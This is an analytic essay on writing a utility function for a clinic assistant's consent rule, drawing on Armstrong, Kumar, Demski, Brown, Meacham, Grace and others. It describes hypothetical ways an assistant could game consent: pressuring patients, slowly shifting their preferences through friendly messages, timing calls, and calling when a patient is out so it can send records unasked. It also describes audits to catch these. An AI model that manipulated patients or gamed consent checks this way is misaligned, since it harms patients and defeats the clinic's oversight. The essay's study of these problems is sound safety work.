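Armstrong and colleagues show how a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximize the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. On the grid, the counterfactual agent treated whatever the mother would have said as correct, and went straight to the right square whenever it already knew what that was.

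In the clinic that last habit would be a breach, since a prediction of the patient's answer is not her agreement, but the counterfactual can still help as an additional condition. Suppose an agreement counts only if the patient says yes and would also have said yes to the clinic's standard letter. If 60% of patients would agree to the letter, and pressure gets a yes from them and from another 30%, then a third of the yeses the assistant gets by pressure don't count. If it can't tell which ones, sending the referral averages 10 − 100/3, or about −23, so it does better to drop the referral and end up with −1. Asking honestly would have averaged 5.

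A history doesn't include the patient's answer to a letter she never received, so the function would need an estimate of it. The clinic can get one for patients in general by sending the letter to a random sample and comparing their rate of agreement with the rate among patients the assistant asks. If 60% agree by letter and 90% agree when the assistant asks, somebody should listen to the recordings to check whether the assistant is pressuring patients.

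Armstrong and colleagues concede that the designer of an uninfluenceable process has to settle a great deal in advance, since a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the process is "asking a parent", the designer also has to define "asking" and "parent", and their paper doesn't cover how to do that. Consent is harder to specify in advance than career advice, because a patient has to be able to change her answer at any time.

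### Agents that can change what people want

The assistant may not need to pressure her. Suppose it spends three months sending friendly messages about how convenient shared records are, and she gradually stops minding. When it then asks her a neutral question, she agrees calmly and sincerely. Raising her chance of agreeing from 0.6 to 0.9 for each of 20 later referrals adds 60 to the assistant's expected utility, so the campaign raises its utility overall if sending the messages subtracts less than that.

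Standard models of AI decision-making use one fixed reward function, so they leave out the possibility that an AI's actions change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces the Dynamic Reward MDP, which has a separate reward function for each set of preferences the person might have. The AI's actions can move her from one set to another, and the same event can receive a different reward under each. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change in this way.

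For the records, the designer must decide which of the patient's preferences count. If the function scores each sending by what she wants at the time, the campaign raises the assistant's score. Scoring by what she wanted at the start removes that incentive, but it also ignores a genuine change of mind, which the consent rule has to respect. The assistant gains only when she becomes more willing, so a partial solution is for the clinic to accept every change towards refusal and examine changes towards agreement that follow a lot of contact with the assistant.

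Forbidding all influence on preferences would go too far. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that the two match, and argues that changing the preference sometimes seems morally right. A patient might refuse consent because she wrongly believes that the specialist reports to her employer. If the assistant corrects her and she then agrees, it has changed her answer, and she would probably thank it.

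### Asking someone whose answer you can predict

Ramana Kumar's *Consent across power differentials* (2024) asks how people can respect the wishes of someone they have a great deal of control over. His central point is that the powerful party can manipulate any measure of that respect, even without meaning to. He describes a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. By choosing the setting, the babysitter more or less chooses what the child will ask for. Kumar deliberately sets aside malice and self-interest to show that a problem remains even when the powerful party means well.

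The assistant is in the babysitter's position if it can predict that a patient agrees 90% of the time in the morning and 60% in the evening. It has to call at some hour, and the hour it chooses determines the chance of a yes. Scoring that choice requires deciding which hour is neutral, and there may be no such hour. It is simpler for the clinic to fix the wording and pick the time at random. The assistant can then still predict the answer, but it can't choose a time or wording that makes a yes more likely.

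Kumar also thinks that a single round of questions followed by an act is too simple a model, because people need recourse and room to change their minds and notice things they couldn't have anticipated. He suspects that the only true solution may be to remove the difference in power, which he doubts is completely possible. One comment on his post compares the problem to that of powerful people who want to avoid flatterers. If they tell everyone this, the flatterers just learn that they must also avoid seeming to flatter. A field for how consent was obtained has the same weakness if the assistant knows what the clinic checks for. Another comment points out that power in one area of life can affect another, as when a boss has a relationship with an employee. If the assistant also books the patient's appointments, she may agree for fear of waiting longer next time, though nobody has threatened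 her.

Another commenter takes the opposite side, arguing that consent assumes a person is the best available judge of her own wellbeing. He would want a much more intelligent and well-meaning AI to steer him away from dangers too complex for him to understand. Someone replying to a related suggestion is wary of paternalism. The commenter's view may suit a toddler near a staircase, but it doesn't suit the records case, because the patient can understand who will read her scans.

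### Asking for permission to ask

In *Alternate Alignment Ideas*, a series of brainstorming posts, Abram Demski (2019) sketches a robot that acts only on its owner's informed consent. It does nothing until it is confident that the owner wants something done and understands the consequences. Even clarifying questions need permission, so its instruction booklet advises the owner to begin by agreeing to discuss commands with the robot. The robot may talk with people about what they want, but it may not set out to convince them.

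Treating a question as an act that itself needs consent deals with nagging. If a patient agrees at registration to one question per referral, the assistant can't ask again after a refusal. But asking scores 5 on average, so permission to ask is now worth 5 per referral, and the assistant gains by pressing her for it at registration instead. In Demski's sketch, a booklet that the robot didn't write handles this first step. The clinic should likewise leave the registration form to staff whose pay and performance targets don't depend on how many patients tick the box.

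Demski lets the robot infer some consent, since requiring explicit consent for everything would mean approving every movement of its arm. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in coffee can add the cream without asking. He proposes requiring more confidence in inferred consent as the stakes rise, so that in practice important matters need an explicit answer. On his account, informed consent doesn't require understanding every effect. Someone can agree to a robot's trip to buy bananas without knowing how it will alter the weather, but the robot needs separate consent to take a route that it foresees will cause a ruinous hurricane. By the same standard, a patient doesn't need to know how the clinic encrypts a file, but she does need to know if sending it will also let an insurer see her scans.

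He admits that the approach faces most of the difficulties of teaching a machine human values directly. The robot has to infer a person's beliefs to know that her consent is informed, and her desires to know that it is consent, but people are often inconsistent about both. It is just as hard to score the difference between talking to people and trying to convince them, because the same sentence can do either and you can't tell from a recording why the assistant chose it.

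## Finding the consent rules that no fixed ranking reproduces

Some consent rules match no utility function that ranks outcomes the same way on every occasion. Every repair so far has assumed that the clinic's rule does match one. Brown gives a general test for rules that don't. The test uses only verdicts, so the size of K doesn't matter. Probabilities don't matter either, because each act in his model has exactly one outcome.

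### Brown's model

The model contains agents and possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. The outcome of an act is the world that would exist if the agent performed it. A choice situation consists of an agent i and a finite set A of worlds, one of which i brings about by acting. The model represents a moral theory as a rightness function R, which picks out the worlds in A that the theory permits i to bring about. Brown writes this set as Rᵢ(A).

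Suppose the patient in the records case would agree if asked. The assistant can then bring about three worlds: it asks and sends the records, it sends them without asking, or it leaves them at the clinic. Under the consent rule, Rᵢ(A) contains the first and third.

A ranking in this model must be complete, meaning that of any two worlds, at least one ranks at least as high as the other. It must also be transitive, so if z ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as x, then z ranks at least as high as x. A rightness function R maximizes a ranking if, in every choice situation, it permits exactly the available worlds that rank at least as high as every other available world. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if its rightness function maximizes exactly one complete ranking.

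He requires exactly one because he uses "the good" to mean the one thing that agents ought to maximize. A theory is therefore not consequentialist if it implies that there is no such thing or more than one.

### Three conditions and a proof

Brown proves that a rightness function maximizes exactly one complete ranking if and only if it meets three conditions.

| Condition | Formal statement | In words |
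|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) | Two agents with the same worlds to choose from have the same permissions |
| No moral dilemmas | Rᵢ(A) is never empty | Every choice situation includes at least one permitted world |
| Dominance | If A and B both contain x and y, and Rᵢ(A) contains x but not y, then Rᵢ(B) does not contain y | If a theory ever permits x while forbidding y, it never permits y when x is available |

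A theory with one complete ranking meets all three, because the ranking is the same for everybody, every finite set has a top-ranked world, and a world ranked below x stays below x when the other options change.

For the converse, Brown ranks world y at least as high as world x if the theory permits y when x and y are the only options. This ranking is complete because the theory permits at least one world in every pair.

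Suppose that y ranks at least as high as x and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank as high as x. Then the theory forbids z when x is the only alternative, so by dominance it also forbids z when all three are available. It must forbid y there too, because if it permitted y while forbidding z, dominance would require it to forbid z when y is the only alternative, contradicting the assumption that z ranks at least as high as y. By the same reasoning, it must forbid x. Forbidding all three worlds would create a moral dilemma, and the theory has none, so the ranking must be transitive.

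The ranking also matches what the theory permits in larger sets. If the theory permits x in a set, x ranks at least as high as every other world there, because losing to any of them in a pair would, by dominance, make x forbidden in the whole set. If the theory forbids x, it permits some other world y in the set, and by dominance x loses to y in a pair. Because the theory is agent-neutral, the ranking built from one agent's permissions works for everyone.

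The ranking is also unique, because two rankings that disagreed about x and y would permit different choices to an agent who could choose only between those two worlds.

The proof needs every finite set of worlds to count as a choice situation. Brown admits that this is unrealistic, because nobody can choose a world in which she never existed. The assumption matters for the ordinary consent rule, which forbids every breach. The assistant can always leave the records alone, so it never has to choose between two breaches. The model includes that choice anyway, and the rule permits neither option. Brown concedes that admitting only realistic choices might be another way to consequentialize. With only those choices, −K × V(h) reproduces the ordinary rule, and so does any other function that gives all histories without a breach the same score and all histories with a breach lower scores. These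 functions produce more than one ranking, which Brown's definition does not allow, but a designer needs only one that works.

The harder cases are consent rules that break a condition in choices people really face. The examples below are constructed for that purpose.

### Rules addressed to each agent

Suppose the clinic's network is misconfigured so that exactly one of two systems, the assistant or the billing system, will send a patient's records tonight without her consent. If either refrains, the other will send them, so both systems can bring about the same two worlds. The consent rule requires the assistant to bring about the world in which billing sends the records, and requires billing to bring about the world in which the assistant does. Because the rule permits different worlds to different agents, it is not agent-neutral.

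The case follows one in Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, about two people who will each murder if the other doesn't. Nair points out that the argument assumes little about goodness and also proves little. If a shared ranking puts either world higher, it requires one of the systems to commit a breach. If it ties the two worlds, it doesn't require either breach, but it doesn't forbid them. The tie is still wrong, but it doesn't refute the idea that doing what is best is always permissible.

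To refute that idea as well, Nair needs a further principle, Unanimity, on which one outcome is better than another if every agent ought to prefer it. He reports a proof that uses cases structured like a prisoner's dilemma. In a clinic version, each system will commit two breaches next week unless the other commits one now, which would trigger a block. The table gives the total breaches by the assistant and then by billing.

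| | Billing refrains now | Billing breaches now |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refrains now | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
| Assistant breaches now | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The consent rule requires each system to refrain whatever the other does. If an obligatory act always has the better outcome, the assistant's duty makes "both refrain" better than "only the assistant breaches", and billing's duty makes "only the assistant breaches" better than "both breach". So "both refrain" is better than "both breach". But each system would commit one breach if both breached and two if both refrained. If each ought to prefer committing one, Unanimity ranks "both breach" above "both refrain", which is a contradiction. Someone who thinks a system should care only about the breach it might commit now can reject that preference, so this stronger argument is less secure than the simple one.

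A designer can avoid both arguments by giving each system its own ranking, as Sen proposed. Brown objects that such rankings are never unique. He combines them into a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and an agent. A pair ranks at least as high as another if its agent commits no more breaches in its world than the other pair's agent commits in the other world. Each agent then chooses the highest-ranked of the pairs that contain it. This gives the right verdicts, but no agent ever chooses between a pair containing itself and a pair containing someone else. One could therefore move all of billing's pairs above or below all of the assistant's without changing any verdict. Any theory that maximizes one ranking of this kind also maximizes others.

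Brown concludes that agent-relative theories require people to maximize many different things, one for each agent. This is a fair objection to the claim that there is a single good, but it matters little to a designer. The order of the assistant's own pairs is unique, for the same reason as before, and only comparisons between agents remain open.

### When two people refuse opposite things

Two people co-own a recording that the clinic holds. The clinic's rule is that it may neither delete a jointly owned recording nor keep storing it without both owners' agreement. One owner refuses deletion and the other refuses storage. Each requirement is ordinary on its own, but the clinic must either keep the recording or delete it, so it breaks the rule either way.

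No complete ranking can forbid both options, because at least one of any two worlds must rank at least as high as the other. A function that subtracts 100 for either breach scores both options at −100 and so permits both. The clinic will do one or the other in any case. Under the rule, it wrongs one of the owners and may owe that person an apology or compensation, but under the function it has done nothing forbidden. The function does still give the clinic a reason to prevent the clash. If one recording in twenty ends in such a clash, recording without settling the matter in advance loses 5 on average, which is more than the 2 lost by asking both people.

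Dreier and Brown both find dilemmas implausible. Dreier therefore excludes theories with dilemmas from his thesis. Brown counts it in favour of consequentialism that it rules dilemmas out, because a theory that implies an answer to a real question can't be empty. Applied to the clinic, this reply means that the rule was badly drafted. That may well be right, and the clinic could decide to continue storage until both owners agree to end it. But that would be a new rule, and the owner who refused storage would lose a protection that the old one gave.

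Another response is to leave the two options unranked. If neither ranks at least as high as the other, neither is at the top, and a function that permits only top-ranked options forbids both. Brown rejects this use of gaps in the ranking. He imagines promising to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain and taking him to Salisbury Cathedral. If the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared, the friend has no complaint, because nothing was more impressive than what he saw. By the same standard, both unranked options are among the best, so both become permissible again.

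Peterson's *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010) defends the view that all moral theories can be consequentialized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would allow for dilemmas, choices in which every option is forbidden, by giving up transitivity. With three options, A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option is outranked by another, so all three are forbidden.

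To fit the recording into this scheme, the clinic needs a third option that somebody has refused, such as giving the recording to an archive. The ranking can then put keeping above deleting, deleting above archiving, and archiving above keeping. If the archive closes, nothing outranks keeping, so the ranking permits it even though the owner who refused storage hasn't changed her mind. To forbid both remaining options, each would have to outrank the other. Even if a cycle counts as a ranking, no utility function can represent it, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next in a circle.

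### The neighbour's parcel

A courier has left your neighbour's parcel on the step. If you can't reach her, you may take it in or leave it. If you can reach her, you must phone before taking it in, though you may still leave it.

| Available options | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Take it in; leave it | Take it in; leave it | None |
| Take it in; leave it; phone first | Leave it; phone first | Take it in |

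This rule breaks dominance. When you can phone, it permits leaving the parcel and forbids taking it in. Dominance then requires that the rule never permit taking the parcel in when leaving it is possible, but the rule does permit this when you can't phone. Fixed scores would have to make the two acts tie when you can't phone and make leaving the parcel score higher when you can. Giving phoning a high score can't explain the change, because leaving the parcel would then no longer have the top score either.

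The rule is menu-dependent, meaning that whether an act is permissible depends on which other acts were available. A clinic would have a similar rule if it let the assistant send urgent records when nobody could reach the patient.

The usual repair is to include the available options in the description of each outcome. "You took it in when you couldn't phone" and "you took it in when you could have phoned" are then different outcomes. Scoring the second −K and everything else 0 gives the right verdicts. Brown's worlds are complete, so they already differ in whether her phone was working. The conflict arises only if the function's input is limited to "parcel taken in, no call".

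A utility function over histories takes as input only a list of what happened. To apply the repair, the history must also record whether a call was possible at the time, even if nobody made one. The clinic's consent record would need to include which numbers and addresses the assistant had for the patient, when it tried them, and how long the referral could wait. The clinic also has to decide when a patient counts as unreachable. Sending an unreachable patient's records after one failed call scores 9, while asking a patient who answers scores 5 on average. If one failed call were enough, the assistant would score highest by calling when the patient was out.

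The repair may also leave the ranking with less content, even if it matches the rule. Brown's objection is again about uniqueness. He finds that if the value of a world depends on the set of alternatives, comparisons across different sets are as arbitrary as comparisons across agents. One could add 50 to every outcome in which the neighbour is out of reach without changing any verdict about the parcel. This freedom is harmless only while nobody can choose which options they will have. If you could switch off her phone, the extra 50 would give you a reason to do it, so a designer has to settle comparisons that the parcel rule does not determine.

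Two fixed rankings can also reproduce the parcel rule, without either ranking depending on which options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both of two rankings. For the parcel rule, one ranking could measure how well the parcel fares, and the other how little you interfere with your neighbour.

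| Act | Care of the parcel | Not interfering |
|---|---|---|
| Take it in | 2 | 0 |
| Leave it | 0 | 2 |
| Phone first | 3 | 1 |

When you can't phone, neither remaining act beats the other on both rankings, so both are permissible. When you can phone, phoning beats taking the parcel in on both rankings but doesn't beat leaving it on both, so taking it in becomes impermissible and leaving it stays permissible. The scores are the same in both cases. The drawback is that an assistant with two scores has no single number to maximize, or to average when it is uncertain. Brown also would not count the pair as a consequentialist ranking, because it leaves some worlds unranked, and he shows that several incomplete rankings then usually fit the same verdicts.

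Rules that require reasonable effort can also violate dominance. Brown's example is a satisficing theory, on which an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much wellbeing as any alternative. Similarly, a clinic might require an explanation at least 0.8 times as clear as the clearest one available. Suppose a letter scores 80 for clarity, a phone call 100 and a video call with an interpreter 120. The minimum is then 96, so the clinic may use the phone or video but not the letter. If the video service is down, the minimum falls to 80 and the letter becomes acceptable. Dominance would still rule out the letter, because the phone is available and permissible in both cases. To restore dominance, the history has to record how clear the clearest available explanation was.

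### A theory that discounts the losses of people who consent

Consent can enter a moral theory without being a constraint. Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, starts from a parent who could work overtime to buy a child a gift, though the parent would lose more than the child would gain. Utilitarianism forbids the overtime, but most people think it is permissible. Some philosophers infer that people may disregard their own wellbeing. Meacham replies that, on that view, others would still have to prevent the sacrifice. A manager who had to approve the overtime would have to refuse, and so would a shopkeeper asked to sell the gift. He thinks the parent's consent explains the permission, and that it works the same way whoever is acting.

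His Consent-Discounting Utilitarianism applies this idea by assigning a limit to each person who validly consents to an act. If the act leaves them below the best result they could have had from any available act, and the shortfall is within the limit, they count as having had that best result. An act is permissible if some choice of limits gives it the highest total utility, summed over everybody.

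Suppose not working gives utilities of 10 and 10, and working gives 8 and 11, with the parent's utility listed first. At a limit of 0, not working has the higher total, 20 to 19. At a limit of 2, the parent's 8 counts as 10, so working has the higher total, 21 to 20. Both acts are therefore permissible.

The theory meets two of Brown's conditions. It has no dilemmas, because setting every limit to 0 gives ordinary utilitarianism, whose best act always qualifies. Its verdicts also don't depend on who is acting, as long as the same people consent. But it violates dominance, as we can see by extending the case so that another shop sells a better gift at the same price and the child is too young to give valid consent.

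| Option | Parent | Child | Total at limit 0 | Total at limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't work | 10 | 10 | **20** | 20 |
| Work, ordinary gift | 8 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| Work, better gift | 8 | 12 | **20** | **22** |

Buying the ordinary gift was permissible while it was the only gift. Once the better one is available, no limit makes the ordinary gift rank highest, although not working remains permissible. Redescribing the history would fix this if it recorded the highest utility each person could have had.

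The theory also differs from the clinic's rule because a refusal can't block a benefit. Suppose sending the records would benefit the patient by 10, but she refuses and agrees to their staying at the clinic. With a limit of 10, leaving the records counts as 10, which ties with sending them, so the assistant may do either. If the specialist also gains 1 from receiving them and hasn't agreed to go without, sending totals 11 and leaving them totals at most 10. The theory then requires the assistant to override her refusal. Meacham notes that a theory with rights as side constraints could use the same kind of discounting, and a clinic would need a combination like that.

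He leaves open whether valid consent must actually be given. On one reading, a person counts as consenting if she would agree when informed, competent and free from coercion. His example is a man from an isolated tribe who is bleeding to death and refuses a needle because he doesn't know what a transfusion is. That reading counts him as consenting, which may save him. It would also allow the clinic's assistant to act on a prediction that a patient would consent, which the consent rule forbids.

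### Consent as the reason for sending

Two assistants each ask a patient for permission to send her records, and send them after she agrees. One does so because she agreed and would not have sent them if she had refused, while the other would have sent them anyway. Their histories contain the same events, so U(h) assigns both a utility of 9.

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that some familiar theories treat such cases differently. In an example from Derek Parfit, a vicious gangster pays for his coffee. He does the right kind of act, but for Aristotle he doesn't act justly, since a just agent chooses just acts for their own sake, and for Kant he doesn't act from duty. Hurley takes these to be verdicts on what the gangster does as well as on his character. A ranking can't give these verdicts unless it includes reasons, and then its best outcome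 is the right act done for the right reasons. Hurley says such a ranking repeats the original theory and is no longer a substantive version of consequentialism.

Hurley uses an analogy to knowledge to answer the objection that reasons bear on how good the agent is, not on whether the act was right. Two people may share a true belief, but if only one has good grounds for it, the other is likely to be wrong next time. Similarly, the gangster might pick a pocket to pay for the coffee, or leave without paying if he learned that the security camera was broken. An assistant that would have sent the records regardless of consent will also send them when a patient refuses.

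The argument applies to a stronger rule than the clinic's, one under which the assistant must send *because* she agreed. The clinic's rule requires her agreement but doesn't specify why the assistant sends. Hurley exempts people who consequentialize only for practical purposes, and a designer can accept a ranking that merely repeats the rule. But in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley also objects to choosing an agent's reasons according to the results they produce, when the agent should be looking for good reasons and acting on them. This objection applies to a designer who trains an assistant to have whatever motive most reliably prevents breaches.

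The designer can still distinguish the two assistants by scoring their plans before the patient answers, because when K is large, a plan to send regardless scores far below a plan to respect her answer. After she has said yes, a function over histories can distinguish them only if the history also records what the assistant would have done if she had said no. A log entry showing that the assistant checked the consent record is not enough, since an assistant can check the record and ignore it. The clinic has to run the assistant on simulated refusals and see whether it sends anyway.

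## Testing whether the utility function rules anything out

Several rules in the last section fit no fixed ranking until the history included more facts, such as whether the neighbour was within reach or what the assistant would have done after a refusal. But if a designer may add any fact to the history, some utility function fits any behaviour, including that of an assistant that ignores consent. According to the triviality objection, saying that an assistant has a utility function over histories therefore means nothing.

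### A utility function for every policy

A policy gives the assistant's next action for every possible history so far. For any policy π, we can define a function that gives 1 to a finished history if every action in it is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 to every other history.

An assistant that follows π always produces a history that scores 1, however the patient replies, so its expected utility is 1. No history scores more than 1, so π maximizes expected utility. The proof holds whatever actions π prescribes.

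π is also almost the only optimal policy under this function. A policy that departs from π with probability 0.2 has an expected utility of 0.8. The only other policies that do as well as π are those that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

One assistant follows the consent rule, another sends every patient's records at once, and a third sends a patient's records only if the patient's surname has an even number of letters. Each maximizes its own utility function over histories.

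The function has to score whole histories. Suppose it instead gave 1 point for each step that follows π, and π would end the conversation after three steps, for a total of 3. Suppose also that departing from π at the third step would keep the conversation going to the tenth. An assistant that did this and followed π at every other step would score 2 + 7 = 9, so an assistant maximizing its score would depart from π.

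Policies that flip coins are a partial exception. The expected utility of a coin flip is an average of the utilities of its two outcomes, so it never exceeds the higher of the two. A utility function can make flipping one of the best policies, since every policy maximizes a constant function, but no utility function makes flipping the only best policy.

The same construction works for a moral rule. It assigns 1 to a history if the rule permits every act in it, and 0 otherwise. This exactly reproduces any rule that always leaves the agent something permissible to do, as the consent rule does.

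### Whether consequentialism becomes empty

Moral philosophers worry that "bring about the best outcome" would exclude no theory. Brown answers with a comparison to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. They used the word for whatever burning releases, so "burning releases phlogiston" sounds true by definition. But it is false, because there is no such substance.

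Brown's "the good", the one thing that agents ought to maximize, works the same way, so the claim that agents ought to maximize it can also be false. He adds that maximizing the good must be sufficient as well as necessary for acting rightly. Otherwise the number of integers would qualify as the good, because no act can change that number and so every right act maximizes it. A constant utility function has the same defect, since every act maximizes it, whether right or wrong.

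The triviality proof doesn't contradict Brown's theorem that only theories meeting three conditions have exactly one such ranking, because the two start from different assumptions. In the proof, the history so far fixes which options are open, so the same option never appears with different alternatives. Brown counts every finite set of outcomes as a possible choice, so a theory can contradict itself from one set to another. The proof also builds a separate function for each agent, while Brown allows only one ranking for everybody.

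Brown's reply saves consequentialism from being empty, and he thinks it also helps consequentialism's opponents. They can say that there is no such thing as the good, instead of making the odd-sounding claim that people should sometimes do less good than they could. But the reply doesn't affect the proof, which needs only one assistant with its own utility function.

### What being a maximizer predicts

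Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, that such systems will pursue goals, and that they will be dangerous if those goals differ from ours. Rohin Shah objected to the step from maximizing to pursuing goals. Grace (2021) restates his objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. An observer who knows only that something maximizes some utility function therefore can't infer anything about what it will do.

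The objection applies to the clinic because a company that promised only that its assistant "maximizes a utility function over histories" would have promised nothing about consent.

Grace has two replies. First, Shah's objection is about what is logically possible, whereas people who worry about AI care about what is likely. Pressure to be consistent may make some behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible.

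Her other reply is that consistency depends on what an agent prefers as well as what it does. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the assistant wants the user to have money and a good membership, it is defeating its own aims and has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

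Grace expects an agent that changes for this reason to end up much as it was, only less wasteful. If it was inconsistent about whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on something like twelve, and is very unlikely to start caring strongly about one exact sequence of trades. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, the pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.

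Grace's replies rebut the claim that coherence has no bearing on behaviour, but they help a designer less, because a function can be consistent and still be wrong. She concedes that an agent which values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change. An assistant with K = 100 on weekdays and K = 5 on Sundays is in the same position. It will send records against patients' wishes every Sunday without being inconsistent. Any pressure to change has to come from the clinic, whose preferences the assistant is frustrating.

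### Losses and gaps

The pressure Grace describes comes from coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or else lose things it values. In AI Impacts' example, someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. This person would pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, ending up with the same fruit and less money.

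People disagree about how far such arguments reach. The *Coherence Arguments* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, lists both Eliezer Yudkowsky's post "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and Elliott Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems".

Thornley's title is accurate for the best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under that theorem, an agent's choices fit expected utility maximization if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One is continuity, which lexical penalties violate. Another is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't cover losses, so it takes a separate argument to show that an agent that fails a condition will lose something.

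It is hard to show that an assistant's preferences are incomplete. Suppose the assistant can send a patient's scans with a covering letter, send them without one, or keep them at the clinic. It prefers sending them with the letter to sending them without it, but has no settled preference between keeping them and sending them either way. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because if it were indifferent between keeping the scans and sending them with the letter, it would prefer keeping them to sending them without the letter.

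An assistant with this gap might give up "send with the letter" for "keep", then give up "keep" for "send without the letter". Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up with something worse than it had. It can avoid this by adding a rule against taking any option worse than one it has already turned down. The rule makes it refuse the second swap, and never requires it to choose something it likes less than another available option.

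So an agent can avoid pointless losses without maximizing any single utility function. This helps a designer who used two scores for the parcel rule, because the gaps they leave in the assistant's preferences won't make it cycle through the same options if it remembers what it has turned down. That memory also makes the gap harder to see from outside, because after the assistant has turned down the letter once, it behaves as if it preferred keeping the scans to sending them without a letter.

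### Scoring only the end state

Maximizing a utility function does rule out some behaviour if the function depends only on the final state. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes an agent moving between states in a deterministic world, where only the final state has value.

Requiring the utility function to depend only on the final state does rule something out. But if the final state includes only where the records are, the requirement rules out the consent rule, because sending the records with permission gets the same utility as sending them without it.

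A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agrees that a maximizer from such a restricted set is more likely to be dangerous, but sees no argument that a superintelligent system would come from that set. The commenter complains that people switch between the claim that some function represents the agent's behaviour, which hardly anyone disputes, and the claim that the agent will look like a maximizer internally or in its use of particular resources, which needs its own argument.

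Training could supply part of that argument. If the clinic grades an assistant only by how many referrals reach the specialist, two histories that end the same way get the same grade, and training doesn't teach the assistant to favor one way of sending the records over another. But this shows only what that kind of grading encourages, not what follows from the assistant being capable or consistent.

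### Measuring how well a function predicts

A utility function may be a poor way to predict behaviour even when it fits perfectly. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching creature. So would a program that models the world, works out the consequences of every movement, and chooses the movement that scores 1, but it would be much longer. A chess program, however, is far easier to predict by assuming that it chooses moves that help it win than by tracing its code by hand.

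*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, quantifies this idea. For a given utility function, the method finds the most random policy that reaches each level of expected utility an agent could achieve. These policies assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. The measure is how accurately the best of them predicts the agent's choices. If the accuracy is high, the agent's performance on that function is unlikely to be an accident.

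Suppose half of a clinic's patients agree to have their records sent, the assistant can send or hold each patient's records, and the function gives 1 for each choice the rule favours (sending after a yes, holding after a no). The most random policy that is right 90% of the time is right on each choice with probability 0.9. The last column of the table gives the gain in bits over a coin flip, which is at most 1 bit for a choice between two options.

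| Assistant | Choices the rule favours | Bits gained per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 100% | 1 |
| Follows it nine times in ten | 90% | 0.53 |
| Sends every patient's records | 50% | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 1 |

The third row is the useful one because it shows that an assistant that sends everything is no more predictable than a coin flip relative to the consent function, although it maximizes a function of its own. The last row needs care because the definition covers every attainable level of utility, including the lowest. An assistant that reliably defies patients is as predictable as one that reliably obeys them, so an auditor has to check whether the assistant is predicted to obey or defy them.

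The measure is informative only because someone chose the function before the auditor watched the assistant. If the auditor could choose any function over histories afterward, the triviality proof would supply one that perfectly predicts any deterministic policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That is a problem for a scientist who wants to know whether a system has goals at all. The clinic wants to know how well one function, which it wrote itself, predicts its own assistant, so it can accept an answer that depends on the function.

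### Counting the numbers

Designers can also object that the function in the triviality proof is useless to them, because they need the whole policy to write it, and once they have the policy they don't need the function. That objection is fair for that function, but whether it is fair for U(h) depends on how much a designer has to specify to write U(h) and how much of the policy U(h) then determines.

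Suppose a conversation lasts ten steps, and at each step the assistant can ask, send or wait. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of actions. An arbitrary utility function needs a separate number for each. If the patient can also say yes, no or nothing after each step, there are 9¹⁰ histories, or about 3.5 billion.

U(h) needs three numbers: 10 for a delivered referral, 1 for a question and 100 for K. It also needs a consent record, which for one document and one specialist only has to store whether live consent exists. If the patient never replies, the score depends only on how many times the assistant asks and how many times it sends. Those two counts can combine in 66 ways over ten steps, so the 59,049 sequences share 66 scores, whereas an arbitrary function could give every sequence a different score.

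Giving different histories the same score commits the designer to claims that may be false. For example, U(h) scores five questions in one afternoon the same as five questions over a month. A patient would surely object more to the five in one afternoon, and if the clinic agrees with her, U(h) is wrong.

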